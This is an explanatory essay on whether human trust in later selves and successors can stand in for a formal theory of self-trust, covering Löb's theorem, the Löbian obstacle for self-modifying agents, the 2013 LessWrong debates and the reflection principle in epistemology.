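# Can human trust in future selves and successors stand in for a formal theory of self-trust?

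## Why is it hard for a reasoner to prove that its successor can be trusted?

A formal theory of self-trust would be a precise account of when a reasoner may rely on reasoning at least as strong as its own without checking each step. The question comes up at every *handover*, when decisions pass from a reasoner to a *successor*. A successor is whatever takes over those decisions, such as a later self, a student, the next holder of an office, or a new or modified machine. Logicians and AI researchers have results about special cases, but no general theory that they regard as adequate.

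People manage without a formal theory of self-trust. They leave decisions to their future selves and train students who will replace them. Some take this as evidence that the theory is unnecessary, or that capable AI systems could work it out when it is needed. Others answer that people change slowly and never rewrite their own cognition, so their example is weak evidence. Judging between these views requires understanding the formal difficulty, which is narrower and stranger than the claim that no mind can trust itself.

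*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this problem for artificial agents. The paper grew out of work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, and two workshops there in 2012 and 2013. It is about agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones in turn, like a tile repeating across a floor. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, obstructs the most direct way of formalising such an agent.

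### Proof, consistency and soundness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* roughly defines a formal system as a set of axioms and rules of inference for generating new theorems. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a machine can check a proof without understanding it. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic, a short list of axioms about the whole numbers.

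A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. Sentences and proofs are strings of symbols that can be coded as numbers, so a system that can do arithmetic can also express claims about what it proves, including the claim that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction" produces a system that is consistent but unsound. It is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot disprove the new axiom, and unsound because the axiom is false.

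An agent handing over decisions wants to be able to say that a system T is sound, meaning that if T proves any sentence S, then S is true. Logicians write this as a separate statement for each S, and the infinite collection of these statements is the *soundness schema* for T.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system T of ordinary arithmetical strength can prove an instance of its own soundness schema, "if T proves S, then S", only when it already proves S.

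T cannot prove even some statements of self-trust that look harmless. Suppose S is "0 = 1". If T is consistent, it has no proof of S, and it also cannot prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T can refute "0 = 1", proving that conditional would amount to proving that T has no proof of "0 = 1", and therefore that T is consistent. Gödel's second theorem is thus the special case of Löb's theorem where S is "0 = 1".

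In the general argument, a logician takes any sentence S and constructs a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent, inside T, to "if T proves L, then S". T can then prove that if it proves L, it also proves S. Now suppose T proves the soundness statement for S, "if T proves S, then S". Together these give "if T proves L, then S". This conditional is equivalent to L, so T proves L. T can also prove that it has proved L, and so it proves S. Since S can be any sentence, a system that proved its whole soundness schema would prove every sentence, including false ones.

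The theorem means that T cannot prove in advance that, in general, whatever it proves is true. T can still use any particular statement S once it has proved S. The theorem also gives no reason to think T is wrong, and someone outside T may have excellent grounds for thinking it sound, as mathematicians generally do for arithmetic.

### An agent that wants to build another

A handover requires that endorsement. In an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, agent A1 reasons in the system T and wants to bring about a goal G. It performs an action only after proving that the action leads to G. A1 has to decide whether to build a second agent, A0, with the same goal, axioms and rule about when to act.

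1. A1 examines A0's design and proves: *whatever action b A0 performs, T proves that b leads to G*. This part is easy. A1 can read it off the design, for instance by verifying that A0's motors start only when they receive a valid proof.
2. To justify building A0, A1 has to prove something else: *whatever action b A0 performs, b leads to G*.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A1 must pass from "T proves that b leads to G" to "b leads to G". That is the soundness schema for T, applied to the sentence "b leads to G".
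4. A1 itself reasons in T. By Löb's theorem, it can take that step only for actions that T already proves lead to G.

So A1 cannot approve A0 in general. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent that must prove its successor's reasoning sound before building it can do so only for successors with weaker mathematics. The same obstacle arises in a version that Soares (2013) gives in *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper*, where an action also passes if nothing important comes of it, and A1 must show separately that an idle A0 does no harm.

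The result is odd because A1 would perform b itself as soon as it found a proof in T that b leads to G. Yet it can't show that another agent doing the same thing, or A1 itself tomorrow, would be acting well. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher who attended MIRI's workshops, pointed out in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* that the programmers trust proofs in the agent's system, or they would have given it another, so it seems the agent should be able to trust them as well.

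The handover is also about as easy as it could be. A0 has the same goal as A1, and A1 can inspect the whole design. There is no value drift (a change in what the successor aims at) and no deception. The obstacle remains even with all the familiar dangers assumed away, so it is separate from them. A proof of soundness would establish that A0's theorems are true, but not that G was a good goal.

### Why each successor would have to be weaker

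A1 can complete the proof if it reasons in a stronger system than A0 does. Let T+1 be the system T with the soundness schema for T added as axioms. If A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 reasons in T, A1 can take the third step above because it has the statements it needs about T. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, since T+1 contains the soundness schema for T but not the one for T+1.

A0 then has the same problem A1 had, because any agent it builds needs a system weaker than T. Starting the line at T+100 allows a hundred handovers before it is back to T. Soares compares this limited supply of handovers to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens each time a cell divides. Starting from an infinite level does not help either. An agent at the first infinite level, above T+1, T+2 and all the rest, has to give its successor a particular finite level, and the count runs down from there as before.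 Higher infinite levels also run out, because the ordinals, the numbers that index such levels, contain no endless descending sequence.

The weakening makes successors less capable. Soares illustrates this with the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones according to fixed rules. Every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic can prove this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights together. A stronger system that can treat the proofs for every height as sound can prove the general result. An agent further down the chain would have lost the ability to prove it, even though each successor was supposed to be an improvement.

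### Why not approve the actions one at a time?

Under Löb's theorem, A1 can still accept "if T proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G", but only for actions b whose safety it has already proved. If A0 had ten possible actions, A1 could check each one and permit only those it proved safe.

If an agent, A1, had to work out in advance everything its successor, A0, would do, it would be doing A0's thinking for it. A cleverer successor is worth building because it will find actions its maker would not have found, in situations its maker did not foresee. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that, in any good theory, an agent should not need to know exactly what its successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In the formalism, A1 may reason about "every action that A0 takes" but may not derive beforehand which actions those will be.

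The Alignment Forum's *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not list the moves it would make, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them a well-founded belief that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask for the same kind of confidence in a system's method when the system is a future version of the reasoner, possibly far more intelligent than the present one.

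In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) writes that an agent seeking permission to perform one action has to justify that action. To delegate, the agent must "globally affirm the correctness" of any judgement the second agent might make. A machine considering whether to modify its own source code faces the same requirement, but it fails earlier because it cannot affirm the soundness of the reasoning it has before the modification.

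### Ways round the obstacle

One attempted fix relaxes the rule for action so that a successor's proofs count without anyone having to assert the soundness schema, but the relaxed rule approves every action. Suppose an agent may act if the action is safe, or if it can prove that the action is acceptable by this same rule. Then "if this action is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable" holds by definition for every action, so Löb's theorem supplies a proof that every action is acceptable. Soares lists this among the failed solutions. It shows that when a rule refers to itself, a change that seems to make it only slightly more lenient can leave it ruling nothing out.

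Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions that work in a technical sense. The first uses an endless series of systems, T0, T1, T2 and so on, where each has axioms endorsing the next one's proofs and none endorses its own. Without further restrictions, T0 can show that each of its own proofs remains valid one place further along, so in endorsing T1 it endorses itself and becomes inconsistent. Adding a condition to each endorsement fixes this. System number n endorses the next one's proofs only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. T0 can check this condition for any particular n but cannot prove that it holds for all n, so it can no longer shift its proofs along the series. However, T0 also proves that ZF *is* inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes. T0 is consistent but unsound, like the enlarged arithmetic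 described earlier, and few people would want a machine to believe what it proves.

The second construction adds a symbol k for a whole number unknown to the agent. As long as k is above zero, the agent may accept a successor's proof, but must replace k with k − 1 in the conclusion. If a successor proves that a plan is safe for k steps, its maker can conclude that the plan is safe for k − 1 steps. Someone reasoning outside the agent's system can show that k could be arbitrarily large, so trust need not run out. But it is hard to say what k refers to from the agent's own point of view, or what it would mean for the agent to believe in k.

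Weaver describes the achievement as an infinite sequence of agents, each with a provable justification for activating the next, and none with deductive power below a level fixed at the start. This prevents the decline, but it does not give a system of beliefs that a sensible agent would want. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. They also said they were not claiming that the difficulty would block AI. Engineers can build a machine that modifies itself without proof that the modifications are sound, but they would lack an account of why it was reasonable for the machine to make them.

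The same problem affects more than agents that do arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model rational agents. In these logics, the agent draws the consequences of what it knows, knows that it knows it, and knows whatever the logic proves. Combining these innocent-looking assumptions with sentences that refer to themselves and the usual further assumptions about knowledge or belief makes the logic inconsistent. The paper also proposes two logics that avoid this, so the obstacle is better read as a constraint on how to model a self-aware reasoner than as proof that none can exist.

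### Three things people call trust

So far, trusting a successor has meant proving that it is sound, i.e. proving from one's own axioms that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem is only about trust in this sense.

A reasoner could instead assign a high probability to its successor being right. Fallenstein called the proof-bound agent a "toy model" and expected any practical AI to reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Fallenstein still cared about proof because the chain of successors could be very long. To be 99 per cent sure that an AI's goals survive billions of rewrites, she said, it would be enough to keep the risk at each rewrite below one in 100 billion. Over a billion rewrites, those risks add up to at most 1 per cent.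 She knew of no method except formal proof that gives such confidence about situations nobody can test. Even a proof would describe the program running on an ideal computer, and a cosmic ray can flip a transistor in a real one, so confidence in the actual system would still be a matter of probability.

Trust can also mean *relying on someone in practice*, which is letting them decide and living with the result. Demski and colleagues define trust in a way that comes close to this: one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it prefers not to. The definition doesn't specify the agent's reasons. A patient who can reach only one surgeon may rely on her at odds he would never accept if there were two, without having put a number on those odds. A retiring teacher relies on students whose future arguments she has never heard. Neither the patient nor the teacher has proved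 anything about the reasoning they depend on. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't count against their reliance, and their reliance doesn't show how a reasoner could get past the theorem.

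## What is the argument from human precedent, and who has made it?

The *human precedent* is the claim that people, scientific communities and institutions already trust successors without a formal theory of self-trust. Spelled out as an argument that AI researchers can do without the theory too, it goes like this:

1. *People trust successors.* This is plain enough for a person and her later self. It is less plain for institutions, which often tie their successors' hands with rules.
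2. *They do so without a formal theory.* Philosophers have proposed rules for deferring to a later self, and mathematicians have habits of checking one another's work, so it matters how much of a theory these amount to.
3. *The results are good enough.* This depends on how well people predict their later selves and keep faith with them, and on how often sciences and institutions go wrong when they change hands.
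4. *AI systems are similar in the respects that matter.* Critics mostly attack this premise, on the ground that people change slowly and cannot rewrite their own minds.
5. *So nobody needs the theory before building such systems.* Even if this follows, there is a further question about *deferral*, which means leaving the theory for capable AI systems to work out.

In the first three premises, trust means practical reliance, so the argument works only if practical reliance is enough for AI systems too. Someone who thinks a self-modifying machine needs proof will reject the fourth premise, no matter how well people manage without proof.

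Jonah Sinick and Jacob Steinhardt pressed the human comparison hardest in 2013. Each used it as one of several supports for a narrower complaint about MIRI's research, and neither set out the argument in this form.

### Sinick on small changes and the Chinese economy

In June 2013, MIRI circulated a draft of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper through a post on the online forum LessWrong, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The post conceded that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it with an analogy to chess. Describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue. But someone who can't give even that description is confused about chess, or about what playing it involves, and has no hope of building a machine that plays well with limited computing power.

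Sinick, who had a doctorate in pure mathematics and said he had no acquaintance with AI problems, doubted that the paper's agents had much to do with any AI that people would build. He wrote that people constantly make small changes to themselves without serious problems. Their goals change, he said, but not drastically, and determined people can generally keep them close to the originals. He asked why AI would be different. He thought it would be enough to start with good goals and keep them fairly stable, even if that left the AI less free to modify itself. He also suggested that a limited AI might solve the problem of stable goals for its more capable successors.

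One reply in the thread was that many pre-modern people would find modern people monstrous. From their point of view, the future has already been lost, because nobody used a procedure that preserved their values. Sinick could accept this and keep his own observation, which is about a single lifetime. If each generation keeps most of its goals and passes on a slightly altered version, no one person drifts far, but the total change over many generations can be enormous. An AI that builds successors, which then build their own, looks more like a line of descent than a single life.

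The Chinese economy came up as one of many possible models of a self-improving AI. Another was a chess program that adjusts how it values positions by checking which valuations win more games. Sinick wrote that a study of how to stop China's gross domestic product (GDP) from falling might conceivably help someone build a safe AI, but that he would bet heavily on other activities, such as spreading concern for global welfare. He asked why an agent that acts only on proofs was a better model than the economy or the chess program. He thought research on that agent had a tiny chance of mattering unless someone could show that it was more than one of, say, 10 billion equally likely models.

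Later in the thread he used the economy as a precedent. He called it a recursively self-improving system with the "goal" of maximising GDP, and said it kept that goal intact pretty well, and better over time. He admitted that the economy could start optimising for something random, but asked why keeping an AI's goal intact should be any harder.

He puts "goal" in scare quotes, and GDP can in fact rise for decades in a system that has no goal of its own. Officials and business owners want growth and change course when it falters, so the steady growth may come from them. If so, the example shows people continually correcting a system, which is reassuring only while they can still do so.

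Yudkowsky answered that he would find the economy interesting only if a paper showed how one economy could build another whose market prices were still guaranteed to derive from the same fixed prices on intrinsic goods. He would regard that as a completely different angle on how a system preserves its goals. He wanted an explanation of why the goals carry over from one system to the next, which growth figures don't provide.

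### Does ordinary learning run into the obstacle?

Another participant called the comparison with people one of "many weak arguments" and extended it from individuals to the species. The participant argued that a very large number of genetic and cultural changes to human thinking have produced people who can change themselves without being stopped by Löb's theorem. These changes probably came about through fairly simple search, without sophisticated mathematical insight, so AI developers might get past the problem in the same way.

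One response was that evolution had to produce creatures that could plan and predict themselves, but not extremely reliably, so it never had to solve MIRI's problem. A person who badly misjudges her future self a few times can still raise children. Evolution's success is therefore good evidence that a rough version of the ability is attainable, but little evidence about whether a very long chain of successors can be as reliable as Fallenstein wanted.

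A commenter also gave examples from everyday improvement. In one, a forecaster and her computer count as a single reasoner, and she upgrades the computer because she expects better weather predictions from it. No Löbian difficulty arises there, or when a person decides to use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, in a certain kind of situation. The commenter suspected that the difficulty matters only to an agent trying to show that one set of fundamental standards of reasoning is better than another. Building a faster computer or finding a better search algorithm doesn't require that.

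Defenders of the paper could exclude both examples, since they meant only *self-rewriting*, which is deliberately and directly editing one's own low-level reasoning. But one of them also argued that the commenter had understated the problem, because an agent has to be able to believe that its own operation will lead to good outcomes whether or not it is about to change anything. The defender's example was an agent offered $10 to kill itself. If the agent can draw no conclusions about the value of what it will do tomorrow, it has no reason to refuse.

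People turn it down, mostly without thinking about logic, but the example shows which ability is in dispute. One participant described the research as seeking an agent that can look at itself, see that new evidence will change its beliefs, and expect to make better decisions as a result. A person who reads up on a disease before choosing a treatment does this. Sinick's chess program learns from its games and gets better without judging whether learning is a good idea, so it is a poor precedent for this kind of trust, although it may be a good model of how some AI systems improve.

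### Steinhardt and Christiano

The second exchange took place under another LessWrong post, *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, which argued that theoretical research often has long, unnecessary delays. One of its examples was a way for a system of probabilities to describe itself consistently, developed by Paul Christiano, a researcher who had taken part in MIRI's workshops. Nobody published this until 2013, though the ideas behind it went back at least to the 1940s.

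Steinhardt, then a graduate student, thought that MIRI had oversold the work. As he understood the case for it, Löb's theorem makes it hard for purely logical systems to reason about their own future behaviour, so it is worth asking whether probabilities help. His first objection was that people seem perfectly able to predict their own future behaviour despite the theorem, and he had yet to see an argument that AIs should be different.

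Christiano agreed that the post had overstated the importance of his result, but said that Steinhardt was missing the point. He argued that, whether or not it is hard to predict one's own behaviour, nobody yet understood a formal framework that could capture reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He was optimistic that a natural framework captures human reasoning, and if so, it contains something researchers don't yet understand. Steinhardt seemed to him to be asking why something should count as an important problem when people can already do it. Christiano didn't insist that a reasoner prove its beliefs, and was happy for it to justify them by any means that worked, including generalising from experience. But he said nobody could explain how this justification worked when a reasoner applied it to itself.

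Steinhardt agreed that the argument Christiano described would be a bad one, but said it wasn't his. He meant that human reasoning seems so far from running into Gödel's or Löb's theorems that they are an abstruse place to start. This is a much better objection. Someone who makes it accepts that the human ability needs explaining but doubts that logicians will explain it. The objection also gives less support to the full argument from precedent, because someone can think MIRI chose a bad starting point and still want a theory before the machines arrive. Steinhardt also didn't think that giving up proof made the difficulties vanish. When another commenter stressed that people predict themselves by rules of thumb, he replied that many of the logical obstacles carry over to such rules, and that any that don't are worth understanding for that reason.

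His second example came from program analysis, the branch of computer science that proves facts about what programs will do. Researchers prove useful facts about programs all the time, even though no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. Steinhardt sketched how an AI might do likewise when replacing the code that chooses its actions. The AI would aim to show that, from some point on, the new code always achieves more than the old.

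The AI first sorts the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups. It then draws an arrow from one group to another whenever any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. The resulting diagram includes every route that is possible in the world, and perhaps some that aren't. A computer can always settle questions about a finite diagram. The AI also doesn't need to analyse arbitrary programs, because it can choose replacements that are easy to analyse.

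Fallenstein replied that the Löbian obstacle is unrelated to the fact that some programs cannot be analysed. Steinhardt had also suggested accepting a modification only if it came with a proof that it was safe. Fallenstein said this was the "obvious" strategy from which MIRI's work begins. The obstacle arises when the modified agent will itself act on proofs. Christiano made a similar point about programs that search for proofs. He said that simple Gödel-style arguments show the desired guarantees cannot be obtained, and that almost any interesting way of reasoning is harder to analyse than a plain search for proofs.

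So program analysis is a precedent for certifying a successor whose behaviour its maker can map in advance. A commenter who knew the field pointed out that its researchers usually do this by designing restricted programming languages in which the undecidable cases cannot occur. Program analysis is a weaker precedent for a successor whose value lies in reasoning that its maker can't foresee. Fallenstein tried to show the difference with a thought experiment in which an emulation of Steinhardt's brain edits itself, but the thought experiment depends on how closely people resemble machines that can edit themselves.

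### An existence proof is not a method

In a footnote to their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff write that if people do have some way past the difficulty, it could presumably be carried over to an AI. This makes the precedent a reason for optimism, because whatever people do is evidently possible, and nothing suggests that only brains can do it. But the footnote doesn't describe what people do.

Human success at trusting future selves and successors is an existence proof that at least one way of doing so works about as well as people's does. It doesn't show which part of human practice makes the trust well founded, how often that part fails, or whether it would still work in a reasoner that was faster than a person or structured differently. A designer needs those answers to build the ability into a machine.

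Sinick replied that people can build a window shade without knowing how it blocks light and still know that it will block light. Similarly, he argued, people need not understand reasoning to build something that reasons. He was right that people can make a thing work without a theory of it. Parents raise children who reason well, though few of them could say what reasoning is. A machine might pick up the human ability in a similarly unexplained way.

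But the owner of a window shade can see at once whether the room is dark, and a bad shade does little harm. The maker of a successor has no such quick check. A machine that copied the human ability without anyone understanding it would also copy the human failure rate, so the argument depends much more on the third premise, that the results are good enough, than Sinick's example suggests.

The footnote's "if" also matters, because people may never have overcome the Löbian obstacle. One defender of the paper remarked that people shown their own source code would say "What?" rather than "Oh dear, a Lobian obstacle". People don't know the exact circumstances in which they will come to believe something, and the obstacle appears only for systems that can state those circumstances precisely. On this reading, people avoid the problem by never demanding a proof, and an AI could borrow their willingness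 to act on good but incomplete evidence.

Even then, we would need to find a theory of when such evidence is good enough. In the 2013 discussion of the paper, one commenter warned that moving to probabilities "softens the impossibility proofs" without showing that self-trust is possible. Some researchers have since become more hopeful. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion, *Seeking Collaborators*, was still looking for a theory but had lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling, because the results for probabilistic agents seemed strong enough and the solutions looked much less suspicious.

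### Does the obstacle rest on a mistaken definition of trust?

A later post on LessWrong made a bolder claim, that the obstacle comes from defining trust badly. Its author accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, and disputed only their relevance. Any agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes that its system of reasoning is sound. It can't prove this within the system, but according to the post it doesn't have to, because soundness is about how the system's symbols relate to the world, which the system doesn't control. The agent can treat anyone else's proofs the same way. For example, it could have a subordinate with more computing power search for proofs, and rely on any that the subordinate found. People believe their own proofs every day without being troubled by Löb's theorem, and the author thought that a definition of trust under which an agent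 can't trust itself must be wrong.

The main critic in the comments asked what such an agent would do differently. Suppose it reasons in a system T and also assumes that T is sound. If it uses that assumption as an axiom, it is reasoning in T+1 rather than T, and it still can't approve a copy of itself. If it doesn't use the assumption in its reasoning, the proofs in the paper apply as before.

The author answered that both agents could hold the larger set of assumptions if each accepted only proofs in T. The critic thought this sounded like a restatement of the obstacle, since each agent would still endorse a weaker system than the one it used. The author agreed that it restated Löb's theorem but denied that any obstacle followed from it.

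The author's arrangement does work for a subordinate that only hands back proofs. It needs no opinion about whether T is sound, because the agent that receives the proofs makes that assumption and the decisions. But a successor that takes over the decisions will eventually have to decide whether to build a successor of its own, and for that it needs the assumption too. Its maker therefore has to endorse its use of the assumption as well as its proofs. The author conceded something close to this by saying that the new definition covers what another agent says, and that making sure that agent will do what it has promised is a separate problem.

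They also argued over a human case, the rogue detective of police dramas, whose superiors expect nothing from his deductions because they think his methods are invalid. The author used him to show that people disagree about which ways of reasoning lead to truth. The critic pointed out that the superiors would often have reached the same conclusion in his position, but still can't accept it from their desks. The critic saw this as the Löbian obstacle, where what lets a reasoner act on its own reasoning isn't enough to let anyone else rely on it.

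## When is it reasonable to trust a later self's judgement?

Philosophers have mostly studied trust in later selves using probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose you learn today that next week you will be 80 per cent confident that your employer is going bankrupt. How confident should you be now? In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen answered that you should already be 80 per cent confident. His *reflection principle* is:

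P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In the formula P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r, A is any claim, P₀ gives a person's probabilities now, P₁ gives her probabilities at some later time, and the bar means "given that". So her present probability for A, given that she will later assign it probability r, should be r. If she doesn't know what she will later think, her present probability should be the average of the values she might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 90 or 50 per cent, she should be at 70 per cent today.

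Under the principle, people should treat their later selves as experts, much as they treat a good weather forecaster. If it had no exceptions, it would be a one-line theory of when to believe a later self.

### The betting argument

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem fair to a person but together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose that on Thursday Ruth thinks there is an even chance that by Friday she will be 80 per cent confident of rain on Saturday. She also thinks that if she does become that confident, the chance of rain will be only 60 per cent. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her such a set of bets.

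1. On Thursday he pays Ruth $60 for a ticket that obliges her to pay him $100 if it rains on Saturday. They agree to cancel the sale if she turns out not to be 80 per cent confident on Friday.
2. On the same day he bets her $10, at even odds, that she won't be 80 per cent confident on Friday.
3. If she is 80 per cent confident on Friday, he sells the ticket back to her for $80.

If Ruth reaches 80 per cent, the bookmaker makes $20 on the ticket and loses $10 on the side bet. If she doesn't, they cancel the ticket and he wins the side bet. Ruth loses $10 either way, although she thought every price fair when she agreed to it. A bookmaker can do this whenever r differs from the probability she now gives to A, supposing she will reach r. If her later self is too cautious instead of too confident, he sells her the ticket on Thursday and buys it back for less on Friday, with each taking the same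 side of the side bet as before.

But Ruth may be right about herself. Perhaps she has noticed that she overreacts to Friday's forecasts. In that case the bookmaker makes money from a weakness she has correctly predicted, and pretending on Thursday that it wasn't there wouldn't remove it.

### Drugs, spaghetti and drink

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples to the reflection principle into six types. In David Christensen's example, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, the principle requires you to be 99 per cent confident now that you will be able to fly. A more familiar case is a man who expects to be drunk at midnight and sure that he can drive home safely. His future confidence gives him no reason to believe now that he will be able to.

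In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will eventually forget this dinner. Your later self will remember only that you have spaghetti on about one evening in ten, and will reasonably put the probability that you had it tonight at 10 per cent. Under the Reflection principle, you should adopt that figure while you are still eating.

Frank Arntzenius describes a traveller who should become less confident about his past even though he forgets none of it. Monks toss a coin to decide whether to take him to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If they go by sea, they will replace his memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. He goes by the mountains, and on the way he should be certain of this. Once he arrives, he still remembers the journey accurately, but he can be only 50 per cent confident that the memory is real.

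A later self can deserve less trust because its judgement is worse or because it has lost information. Briggs reports Adam Elga's view that you should defer to your later self if you trust both your future memory and your future judgement.

Replying to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) observed that their cases mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disorder his mind. He defended the principle again, this time without relying on Dutch books. Jonathan Weisberg objected that the new argument failed to distinguish the opinions a person might actually come to hold from those she thinks she might come to hold.

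Briggs says that a Dutch book shows incoherence only if the same bets would lose money in every possible situation, including those where the person has different beliefs and would never have accepted the bets. Someone who gives 60 per cent to rain and 60 per cent to no rain will pay $60 for a $100 ticket on each, and will lose $20 whatever the weather. Ruth's loss depends on what she comes to believe on Friday, so by Briggs's test it doesn't show that she is incoherent. She is *self-doubting*, meaning that she suspects she will be incoherent, and a person can have excellent grounds for suspecting that.

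Critics have attacked Briggs's test without reviving the original argument. *Diachronic Dutch Books* argues that the test is too strict about coherence, because it counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) rejects the betting argument for a different reason: it needs dubious assumptions about infallibility. Without them, a person can violate reflection and still avoid a sure loss if her probabilities obey the usual axioms and she updates them on evidence in the standard way.

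### When the principle holds, and how to correct it

The standard way of updating is *conditionalization*. If you learn E and nothing else, your new probability for A should be the one you previously gave to A on the supposition that E was true. Briggs proves that reflection follows from the axioms of probability if two conditions hold:

- You are certain that your later self will conditionalize, at least where A is concerned.
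- You are certain that whatever your later self takes as evidence will be true.

The proof also assumes that you know your own present probabilities perfectly, that the possible bodies of evidence cover every case without overlapping, and that you are certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

Hardly anyone can be certain of all this. If you have even a slight suspicion that you will slip up, the conditional version of the principle gives you no advice. Briggs therefore adds a correction:

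P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is how much you now expect r to exceed what sound reasoning from true evidence would support. If you expect your later self to be too cautious, D is negative and you should be more confident than your later self will be.

Suppose your later self reports being 80 per cent confident of something. When you are sober, the things you believe with that much confidence turn out to be true 80 per cent of the time. When you are impaired, they turn out to be true only 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that, given the report, there is a 25 per cent chance that you will be impaired. Your present probability should then be:

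0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.675

The report warrants 67.5 per cent confidence. In the formula, r is 0.80, and D is 0.125 because there is a one-in-four chance of being 50 percentage points too confident.

The 25 per cent has to be the chance that you are impaired *given the report*, which may be very different from how often you are impaired. If drink makes you bolder, a disproportionate share of your confident reports will come from evenings when you are drunk. Suppose you are impaired on 25 evenings out of 100, and you report 80 per cent confidence on 15 of those and on 15 of the 75 sober evenings. Half of your confident reports then come from an impaired self, and any such report justifies only 55 per cent confidence.

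The same correction handles the drug case. Taking LSQ makes it no more likely that you can fly, so D accounts for the whole difference between 99 per cent and your present probability, and you should ignore the report. The correction also gives sensible results when trust is partial. In Patrick Maher's example, you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, but you also know that he will talk you into complete certainty whether he knows or not. If you learn that you will be certain of heads, you should be 95 per cent confident now, because Persi would be right half the time even if he were guessing.

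A low D, even a D of zero, doesn't by itself mean that a later self is reliable. A man who expects to misjudge his evidence, but has no idea in which direction, should follow reflection as closely as someone who expects to judge it well, because his overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

Briggs invented the example that most challenges the comparison with successors. You are an agnostic deciding whether to take a doctorate at William James University, where the professors all think that people may choose what to believe. You are 90 per cent sure that studying there will make you believe in God. You should discount your future faith if you think the university will ruin your standards, but you should already move towards belief if you think it will make you sensitive to evidence that you now miss. Most people choosing a university for themselves, or sending a child to one, would say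 that it does some of both.

Briggs's account can cover an education that supplies new evidence, but not one that gives you good reason to doubt conditionalization itself, because it assumes that you are certain of that rule. This limits its use as a formal theory of self-trust. It explains why you should trust a later self who knows more and reasons by your present standards, but on this account a successor with better standards than yours looks like one who has gone wrong.

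The correction is also only as accurate as a person's estimate of D. The correction follows from the probability axioms alone, and Briggs compares it to Bayes' theorem, which also expresses a probability that is hard to work out in terms of easier ones. But the person still has to use her present memory and judgement to estimate the 25 per cent and the 30 per cent.

### Checking your faculties with the same faculties

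If your present judgement might also be impaired, you can check it against your past record, but you have to use your present memory and judgement to do so. William Alston, an American philosopher, called this problem *epistemic circularity*. His main example was sense perception. Someone who wants to show that her eyesight is reliable can list occasions when she thought she saw a cup and there was one, but she knows about the cups by looking. She has to rely on her eyesight to accept the premises of her argument, but the argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because "my eyesight is reliable" is not one of those premises.

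In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), Alston argued that an argument like this can still justify its conclusion. If a belief is justified whenever it comes from a source that is in fact reliable, then a person with good eyesight is justified in her beliefs about the cups before she has shown that her eyesight is reliable. She can then use those beliefs as evidence that it is. But this works only if her eyesight is in fact good, and a crystal-ball gazer can construct an argument of the same form by checking the ball's predictions against the ball.

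Alston found that unsatisfying, and in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993) he gave a more practical defence. People form beliefs through perception, memory and reasoning, and these practices are deeply embedded in their lives. People can't test all of these practices without relying on some of them, and any replacement would have the same problem. So it is reasonable to go on using them, and to treat them as reliable, as long as they don't keep producing contradictions or conflicting with one another.

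Richard Foley reached a similar conclusion in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001). He thought philosophers should stop looking for a guarantee that their faculties are reliable, because every inquiry involves some faith in the faculties it uses. He held that a person's trust in her own opinions is reasonable if they would stand up to her own deepest criticism. But if psychologists show that people are bad at using short interviews to predict who will do well in a job, she has a reason to stop trusting her own predictions of this kind, even though she must use her judgement to understand the psychologists.

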